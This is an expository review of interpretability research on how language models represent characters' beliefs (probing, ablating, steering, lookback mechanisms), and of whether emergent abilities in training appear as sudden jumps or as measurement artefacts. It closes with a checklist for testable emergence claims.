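Robust belief tracking has no clear starting date. The abilities involved arrived piecemeal over several years, and none of the studies identifies a single model in which they all appeared together. In 2023, GPT-4 could usually take into account what a character had heard from others, and by 2025 reasoning models could handle see-through boxes and labels that characters had written themselves. But o3-mini still attributed false beliefs to people who had none, and several models tested in *EnactToM* could answer questions about beliefs but failed to act on the answers.

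## Whether models have distinct machinery for tracking beliefs

Test scores can't fully show how a model reaches its answers, but researchers can also examine the network's internal workings. They might find the kind of internal variable that the strictest sense of emergence requires, such as a record of where John thinks the cat is.

### Probing, ablating and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

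In probing, researchers record a model's activations while it processes many stories, then train a simple classifier to predict something from those activations, such as whether John knows that the cat has moved. If the classifier works on new stories, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it.

Ablating means removing or damaging part of the network to see what gets worse. If false-belief scores fall, the model needed that part, but it may need the same part for almost everything else. A drop in scores alone therefore doesn't show that the part is specialized for tracking beliefs.

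Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. If the answers change as predicted, activations of that kind can influence behaviour, though the model may not normally rely on them. A more precise method copies activations from one story into the matching place in another, so researchers can predict exactly which answer the model should switch to.

### Reading a character's view

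The main stories in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) involve a change that a character either sees or misses. For example, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The model then reads a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". The researchers trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether Noor would think it was true.

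In Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes on many attention heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes for Noor's view did no better than chance on most heads, but were right more than 80% of the time on a group of heads in the middle layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes this to mean that the model represents the two perspectives separately.

Predicting whether Noor believes a statement is harder than predicting whether it is true. The coworker always swaps the milk, so a statement is true whenever it names the new milk, regardless of what Noor saw. Whether Noor believes it depends on both which milk it names and whether she saw the swap, and neither fact alone helps predict her belief. The probes' success is therefore good evidence that the network combines the two facts, but it doesn't show that the network uses the result to answer questions.

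*Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The final version, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), covers twelve models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families. Even in the smallest model, probes identified whether the statement was true with 95% accuracy. For the character's view, accuracy generally rose with model size, reaching about 60% in Pythia 12B and 80% in Llama 2 13B, which was trained on nearly seven times as much text. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, so the original probes did not succeed merely because they had many adjustable parameters. But the results were sensitive to changes in the prompt, even additions meant to help, such as specifying that the statement refers to the end of the story.

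Tuning raised the accuracy of these probes by up to 29 points in Llama 2 7B and 26 points in Pythia 6.9B, but made little difference in Llama 2 70B. Tuning apparently changed how the smaller models represented beliefs, or at least made those representations easier to read. If it had only taught the models to report beliefs they already represented, the probes should have worked about as well before tuning. In Llama 2 70B, pretraining had already formed most of the representation.

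Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the representation affects answers. They pushed the activations of selected heads in the direction that the probes associated with "true for Noor, but not in reality". The last column below shows how often a model got both the false-belief and true-belief versions of a story right.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% to 66% | 95% to 85% | 31% to 58% |
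| DeepSeek-7B | 47% to 74% | 73% to 63% | 37% to 38% |

Pushing in random directions had little effect. Mistral's gain looks like a real improvement because the model got many more pairs right. DeepSeek's false-belief score rose by almost as much, but the model mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

The direction found with belief questions also helped Mistral predict what a character would do, raising its false-belief accuracy from 30% to 40%. So the representation is not tied to one form of question, but it could encode something broader than belief, such as which of two versions of events a question is about.

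### A few parameters with many jobs

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters that matter most to performance on Kosinski's tasks. They estimated how much a small change to each parameter would hurt a model's performance on similar stories, selected the parameters with the largest estimated effects, and excluded those that also mattered most for predicting ordinary web text. They then replaced each selected parameter with the average of the unselected ones in the same part of the network.

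The changes affected at most about one parameter in 20,000, and often far fewer. Llama 3 8B's average score on the false-belief stories and their controls fell from 62% to 49%, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 67% to 43%. Across fourteen models, scores fell by about 12 points on average. Changing the same number of parameters at random had almost no effect.

The size of the drop is somewhat exaggerated, because the team tried a range of settings for each model and reported the one that lowered performance the most. The drop was also not always on false-belief stories. In the tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, the score on false-belief contents stories rose from 18.5% to 54.5%, while the score on the version where someone tells the character the truth fell from 77% to 40%. The model's overall average hardly changed.

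*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* cites this work as having isolated parts of the network that seem to specialise in false-belief reasoning. The work's other results make such specialisation unlikely. The same changes made most of the models worse at repeating a passage word for word and at answering the exam questions in MMLU. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to how these models track word positions. A model that tracks them poorly will have trouble with any story, whether or not it involves beliefs. Jamba, the one model in the study that handles position differently, had no such vulnerable set of parameters, and its average score rose slightly.

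### Looking back to find who knows what

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a model answers belief questions. It covers two Llama 3 models, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 14B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person had no way of finding out.

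According to their account, the 70-billion-parameter model solves the problem in stages:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. At each drink, it stores the marks of the character and container that belong with it.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, it uses their marks to look back and find the matching position, "second drink".
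4. It looks back again to find which drink is in that position, and answers "coffee".

To test this, the team copied activations into this story from another one, where the character and container in the question came first and the answer was "tea". Copying from a late layer made the model answer "tea", as expected if it had already retrieved the drink. Copying from layers 34 to 52 made it answer "beer", which was not the answer to either story. This would make sense if the copied activations represented "first drink", because beer is the first drink in Bob and Carla's story. Each experiment used 80 cases.

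This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the proposed mechanism predicted an unusual answer in advance. The mechanism also comes close to the small set of internal variables that the strict sense of emergence requires. But the team used only questions the model had answered correctly, so the account explains the model's successes better than its failures.

Most of the mechanism is not specific to beliefs. A model could use the same steps to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", and Prakash and colleagues think lookbacks are important for reasoning about text in general. The part most closely connected to theory of mind handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The model attaches a mark to that sentence and later uses it to retrieve information about Carla, which changes its answer about what Bob believes is in the cup from "unknown" to "coffee".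 The team is less certain what that information is.

Even this part deals only with who knows something, which is simpler than false belief. Bob and Carla each handle a different container, so neither ends up with an outdated belief about a swapped drink. The team also found evidence of the mechanism in the set of stories that includes Noor's, where characters do hold false beliefs.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* gives further evidence that the machinery is general. Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." They found that Qwen2.5 14B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B store both colours in the same format, with nothing to mark one as a belief. When they transferred activations that controlled the believed colour to the question about the real one, the activations had between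 87% and 95% of their full effect. When the model reads the question, a separate process selects which colour to report. In a companion paper, the team reports that the same arrangement handles fiction, hypothetical situations and different times. A model may therefore treat "Anna thinks the cup is blue" much like "in the film, the cup is blue".

This fits a behavioural result from *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), which found that much of the difficulty of theory-of-mind tests comes from keeping track of what happens in the story. Models given a reliable record of events had much less trouble with beliefs than their original scores had suggested.

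Models could still track beliefs with general machinery. People presumably also use general memory and language skills to follow what Anna thinks. But if most of the machinery is general, its formation would mean that models had learned to track stories, and theory of mind might need only a small addition.

### A direction for "thinks"

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn used steering to investigate why the word "thinks" makes models more likely to give false-belief answers. In the tuned version of OLMo 2 7B, they compared activations at the end of passages that differed only in whether the final sentence said "thinks" or "goes to get". They took the average difference as a "think" direction, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations for other passages. For each of the twelve scenarios, they calculated the direction from the other eleven, so it could not contain details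 of the story they were testing.

The effects were strongest in layers 10 to 12.

| Story | Final sentence | Adding the direction | Subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | "goes to get" | more accurate | less accurate |
| False belief | "thinks" | less accurate | less accurate |
| True belief | "goes to get" | less accurate | more accurate |
| True belief | "thinks" | little change | more accurate |

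Nearly all of these results are what we would expect if adding the direction pushed the model towards the object's old location and subtracting it pushed the other way. The exception is that accuracy fell when Kouwenhoven and colleagues added the direction to false-belief passages that already said "thinks". Accuracy on those passages was already close to its maximum, and they suggest that a redundant push may simply have been disruptive.

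The experiment supports the team's explanation of the bias, but it did not find a mechanism for tracking beliefs. The paired passages differ in wording and not in what the character saw, so the direction can't represent the character's knowledge. The direction may also not be specific to questions about people. If adding it also changed the model's answer about where the book really is, it would reflect a general preference for the old location. The team leaves such factual checks to future work.

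A better test for belief tracking would be to calculate a direction from passages with the same final sentence, where the character saw the object being moved in half of them and missed it in the other half. Adding that direction should change the model's prediction of where the character will look, but not its answer about where the object is.

### When the machinery forms

All these experiments used finished models. Finding a mechanism in one does not show that it appeared suddenly, because it could have developed gradually during training. Comparing models of different sizes doesn't settle the question either. Zhu and colleagues list how belief representations develop during training as a question for later research.

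Scores may also be a poor guide to when a mechanism forms. Steele and colleagues asked models what one character thinks another believes. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B got 9% right and the tuned version 94%, but the base model got everything right when a prompt led it through the reasoning. The prompt may have supplied some of what the model needed, but much of it was probably there before tuning.

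In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied when a simpler mechanism, the induction head, forms during the training of many models. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears early in a text and "Mrs" appears again, the head attends to what followed "Mrs" the first time and makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" next. The heads formed in a narrow window early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the small models. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

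Olsson's team had evidence beyond this timing. Models with only one layer, which can't normally form induction heads, did not show the same improvement. When the team changed the design to make the heads easier to form, the timing of the improvement shifted. Removing the heads from small models greatly weakened the ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the improvement.

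Induction heads can form quickly while a model is only learning to predict text, but they provide little evidence about when belief tracking develops, because lookbacks work differently. Prakash and colleagues explain that a lookback copies the same information to two places so that the model can later match one copy with the other. They cite an experiment that may be a closer comparison, in which another team trained a network on simple computer programs. The network learned to track which value belonged to which variable in three distinct phases, moving from shallow rules to a systematic method.

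To find out when belief tracking forms, researchers could repeat the copying experiments on many checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B or 32B. They would copy only the activations that encode whether a character saw the move, and measure how far this shifts the log-odds for where the character will look, not just how often the answer changes. They would also need to choose the stories in advance, because early checkpoints answer few questions correctly, and search for the mechanism again at each checkpoint in case it moves between layers.

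The checkpoints would have to be close together. Those that Kouwenhoven's team tested were 100 billion tokens apart, forty times the length of the change that Olsson's team observed. To fill such gaps, researchers could use Ai2's code and training text to retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next, saving more checkpoints along the way. They should also repeat the experiment with different random starting values to see whether the timing is due to chance.

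Researchers should also test the same checkpoints on matching stories without beliefs, such as one about an old photograph that shows the cat in the basket. If the effect of what the character saw stayed near zero for a long time and then rose within a few checkpoints, while the results for photographs hardly changed, belief tracking itself would have emerged suddenly. If both rose together, the sudden change would be in the model's general ability to distinguish between different versions of a situation.

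## Which other sudden abilities survive the same tests

Nobody has yet run those experiments on belief tracking, but researchers have run similar ones on simpler abilities, such as adding numbers, copying text and answering exam questions. Some sudden rises disappear under a better measure, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. Others remain, and they help show what evidence is needed to establish that an ability really jumped.

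### Leaving chance at the same loss

Du and colleagues trained more than thirty models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text to see how well pretraining loss predicts scores on twelve tests. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The team tested these three about every 43 billion tokens of training.

On four of the tests, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved. Two of these tests are sets of exam questions (MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese), and the other two are sets of arithmetic word problems in the same two languages.

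Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions by the probability of the right option, which also stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, started improving earlier, but they argue that this early improvement was not meaningful. On a question with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, even though neither model's answers depend on the question. The Brier score fell below 0.75 only after the loss had fallen below 2.2.

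They make the same objection to the experiment in which Schaeffer and colleagues made LaMDA's jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score. By their estimate, only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on those tasks, so the smooth improvement in the smaller models' scores did not show that they were getting better at the tasks. The estimate depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the score.

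The evidence for the threshold is narrower than "more than thirty models" suggests. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on the four hard tests, so the threshold rests on three training runs. It is also a bend in the curve and not a jump, because scores climbed gradually once they had left chance. (Berti and colleagues describe the improvement as abrupt, which is stronger than what Du and colleagues report.)

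OLMo 2's false-belief scores have a roughly similar shape, staying at chance early in pretraining and then rising. If someone plotted them against loss and found that every model size that improved rose above chance at the same loss, the result would support Kosinski's link between theory of mind and language skill much better than the GPT series does.

### Where partial credit is not enough

Berti and colleagues think Schaeffer and colleagues explained away too many sudden abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on their longer arithmetic test on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. They also counted a result as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100, meaning the total rise was more than a hundred times the typical step between models. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. Even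 a cutoff of 20 may be too strict, since Berti and colleagues' own example of a discontinuous jump, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, has an emergence score of only 8.5.

They also list four tasks on which performance jumps even when answers get partial credit: an arithmetic task, one about chemical elements, translation between French and English, and transliteration into the phonetic alphabet.

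These counterexamples are weaker than they look, because partial-credit metrics still grade only the text a model writes. Suppose the probability of the right word rises from 5% to 30%, but the same wrong word remains the most likely. At temperature zero the model still writes that wrong word, so no measure of its written output changes. The six tasks on which Wei and colleagues saw this pattern included some scored with BLEU, which gives partial credit for overlap with a reference text. So the four tasks show that partial credit doesn't always smooth a curve, but they don't show that the underlying probabilities jumped.

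*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) provides a better counterexample because it measures loss directly. Its experiments trained models on invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text. According to Berti and colleagues, when the biographies made up less than a critical share of the text, models memorised almost nothing from them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds also appeared in the loss on held-out text.

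The proposed explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training allocates it to whatever lowers the total loss most. Learning a small set of biographies doesn't lower the loss enough to receive capacity until the model is large enough or the biographies are common enough. False-belief stories are presumably a small part of the web too, so the same could in principle happen with them. But a general method for tracking beliefs would also help to predict novels, gossip and court reports, so a model should learn it much earlier than an isolated fact.

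### Luck between training runs

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes to find out how much performance depends on the random values that training starts from. The networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they split into a group that did well on the longer sums and a group that did badly. The share that did well rose fairly smoothly with network size.

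A smooth rise in the chance of success can easily look like a jump if researchers train only one model per size. Suppose the chance of success at four sizes is 10%, 35%, 65% and 90%. A series with one model of each size will show a clean switch from failure to success about 71% of the time. The switch will come between the two middle sizes in about half of those cases and earlier or later in the rest. Someone who repeated the experiment might find a clean jump at a different size.

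The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. So the difference between successful and unsuccessful networks was real. Depth also had a real threshold, since highly successful networks first appeared at three layers.

Their experiment with MMLU is closer to ordinary language models but harder to interpret. Training 80 language models from scratch would have cost too much, so they made 80 copies of Qwen2.5, an already trained model with half a billion parameters, and gave each copy new random values in the last attention layer and the output layer. They then trained each copy further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored close to 0% and another scored 25% or more.

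Yet guessing would score 25% on questions with four options. The lower group mostly failed to give a valid option, so the copies differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format, not in how much they knew. Unexpected first words cause a similar problem in Kosinski's scoring.

A third experiment, on grammar, is a more interesting parallel to false belief. In English, "The dog that can bark will sleep" becomes "Will the dog that can bark sleep?" A network might learn that the main auxiliary verb moves to the front, or the simpler but wrong rule that the first auxiliary does. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks on sentences that fit both rules. On sentences that distinguish the rules, most of the six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Most three-layer networks scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Tracking a character's belief and naming the object's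 real location could compete in the same way, so a second training run of the same GPT model might have produced a different strategy.

Skill at arithmetic can appear suddenly or improve smoothly, depending on the set-up. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), networks trained on nine-digit addition improved smoothly. On three-digit addition, accuracy on new sums jumped in one run but never rose above guessing in another, which used the same procedure with different starting values.

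### A jump within one run

The best recent evidence of real jumps comes from models trained only to predict text. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues, uses Pythia models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Each size has ten training runs, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for most of training. One task was to finish repeating a string of numbers.

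In a 410-million-parameter model, the probability of the right number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 60% in a very short interval. The timing of this rise varied between runs. It usually came earlier in larger models, and it never happened in some of the smallest.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues also put attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it. These patterns determine how much each head draws on each earlier token. The swap gave the earlier model most of the later one's performance, which a change in the scoring rule couldn't do. One of the important heads had learned to attend to the previous token, and another had learned to find what it should copy.

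Raw probability may still exaggerate how sudden the change was. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is nearly invisible on a graph of raw probability, but in log-odds it is almost as large as the rise from 1% to 60%. The attention patterns could therefore have been forming for some time before the curve visibly rose.

Each test also used a single example, because the models learned different examples of the same task at different times. An average over many examples would rise more gradually. Some researchers think language models improve this way in general, acquiring many small skills abruptly while the total loss falls smoothly. Answering belief questions probably requires several such skills, including finding who put the object where and checking who was in the room. If models acquired each skill suddenly but at different times, the average score could still rise smoothly.

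The tasks were elementary and the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so nobody knows whether belief tracking develops this way. Researchers can't use these Pythia models to find out, because even a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model performed at chance on false-belief passages in tests by Rivière and colleagues.

The Pythia runs also complicate Du and colleagues' result. According to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, models of the same size reached similar training losses but differed greatly in what they could do. Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who trained two copies of Llama 2 7B further on Basque, one of them with some English mixed in. Both copies predicted Basque text equally well, but only the one trained with English showed a sudden rise on multiple-choice tests.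 Du and colleagues had limited their claim to models trained on the same text, so the Basque result doesn't refute it. Still, a low enough loss may be necessary for an ability without guaranteeing it.

### Familiar phrases first

An ability can also seem to arrive late because a model handles familiar examples before unfamiliar ones. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, tested small models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They separately scored the pairs whose key phrases appeared in the training text and those whose key phrases did not. On five points of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy on the pairs with familiar phrases before the others.

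To check that the delay wasn't an accident of how they had divided the sentences, the researchers compared it with the delays in 1,000 random divisions. But they dropped a sixth point of grammar because it showed no delay, so we can't infer from the study how common such delays are.

A combined score would have hidden the difference between remembering a phrase and applying a rule. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly separated familiar from unfamiliar Sally–Anne stories, but they had to judge familiarity from the stories, without access to the models' training text.

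### Explanations that need no new ability

Lu and colleagues (2023) questioned what emerges rather than how quickly. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model could have memorised, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that supposed emergent abilities come mainly from in-context learning (the use of examples in the prompt), along with memory and knowledge of language.

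This doesn't easily apply to false belief, because Kosinski's prompts contained no worked examples, and neither did the passages on which OLMo 2 32B got 73% before any tuning. Memory and knowledge of language remain possible explanations, since models seem to rely on the usual plot of such stories and on how people use "thinks".

Berti and colleagues also doubt that the conclusion holds for later models, which do far better on hard reasoning problems. That is a fair criticism of any general claim that language models can't reason. But later reasoning models write out their steps before answering, so their scores don't show what the 2023 models could do without examples.

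A flat average can also hide two opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2024), whom Berti and colleagues discuss, sorted exam questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends cancelled out for a while, so the average stayed level, then climbed steeply once both scores were rising. Something similar happened in OLMo 2, where false-belief scores with "thinks" rose while true-belief scores fell. If a still larger model stopped failing the true-belief passages, its average would rise sharply, although part of the improvement would come from no longer repeating an earlier error.

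The largest survey of models, by Sun and Wang (2025), found no jumps. It analysed public scores for 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Berti and colleagues report that performance changed continuously with size on all twelve, sometimes levelling off or falling. This is good evidence that these abilities don't appear at the same number of parameters in every model, but much weaker evidence against jumps within a family of models. If one family jumped at 3 billion parameters, another at 7 billion and a third at 20 billion, the combined curve would look gradual.

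### The false-belief series in comparison

The next table compares Kosinski's 2023 series with the best evidence on two other abilities and with the later work on OLMo 2.

| | Addition | Exam questions (MMLU) | False belief, GPT series | False belief, OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known scale | yes | yes | estimates for several models, none for GPT-4 | yes |
| Continuous measure | loss on the worst token | probability of the right option | probabilities for a few stories | log-odds at widely spaced checkpoints |
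| Many models | 200 runs per size | three long runs with many checkpoints; 80 altered copies of one model | eleven models, seven of them at zero | four sizes, 50 checkpoints each |
| Fixed training recipe | yes | yes | no | nearly; larger models had more text |
| Agreement on what the test measures | yes | partly; it mixes knowledge with answer format | no | no |

Addition survives these tests best, mainly because studying it in small networks takes little compute. If a network reliably adds new 40-digit numbers, nobody disputes that it can add, but people still argue about whether a model that passes Kosinski's controls tracks beliefs.

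A model's size is only a limited guide to when an ability will emerge. In Wei and colleagues' list, MMLU performance emerges at 175 billion parameters in GPT-3, 280 billion in Gopher and 70 billion in Chinchilla, although the three results cover different sets of subjects. The thresholds are much closer when measured by training computation, at 3.1 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and 5.0 × 10²³ for the other two. A graph of scores against parameters would therefore suggest large differences between model families that mostly reflect how long each model trained.

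The GPT series met almost none of these conditions, so its results could not show whether there was a jump. Steady improvement could have produced the same results under all-or-nothing scoring. A single lucky training run or new training data could also have produced them. Another possibility is that belief tracking appeared abruptly in GPT-4 and earlier models had relied on shortcuts.

### What a claim of spontaneous emergence should report

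*From Approximation to Emergence* treats emergence as a statement about a sequence of models and a specified measurement. By that standard, "theory of mind emerged in GPT-4" isn't yet a claim that anyone can test. The cases above suggest that a testable version should report:

1. which models the claim covers, which measure it uses, and whether "emerged" means a jump, a by-product or something else;
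2. each model's parameters, training tokens and computation, its loss if all the models trained on the same text, and every known change in the training recipe;
3. a continuous measure of how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one, with the value that guessing would give;
4. separate scores for each kind of question, so that opposite trends can't cancel out;
5. how many training runs there were at each size, and how many succeeded;
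6. how far apart the models or checkpoints are around the rise;
7. scores on matched questions that require the same reading and answer format but no reasoning about beliefs;
8. what the training text and post-training examples contained that resembled the test, and what the developers rewarded.

The last item matters most for the word "spontaneous", because the shape of a curve can't show whether anyone was aiming for the ability.

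Kosinski met some of these requirements. He asked factual questions about every story, reported the two kinds of task separately and published the models' responses. He couldn't have supplied the training details or the number of runs, which only OpenAI knew.

Researchers who claim that a model has developed a new internal organisation should also measure its behaviour and internals at the same checkpoints, because *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the two need not change at the same time or equally abruptly.

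No company will train GPT-4 two hundred times to learn how often the resulting models pass a false-belief test. But a developer could publish the sizes, losses and checkpoint scores from a single run, and researchers could limit their claim to that run. Researchers could also train many small models to estimate how much results vary by chance, though small models may not track beliefs well enough for this to work. They could supply most of the list for OLMo 2 from material that is already public.
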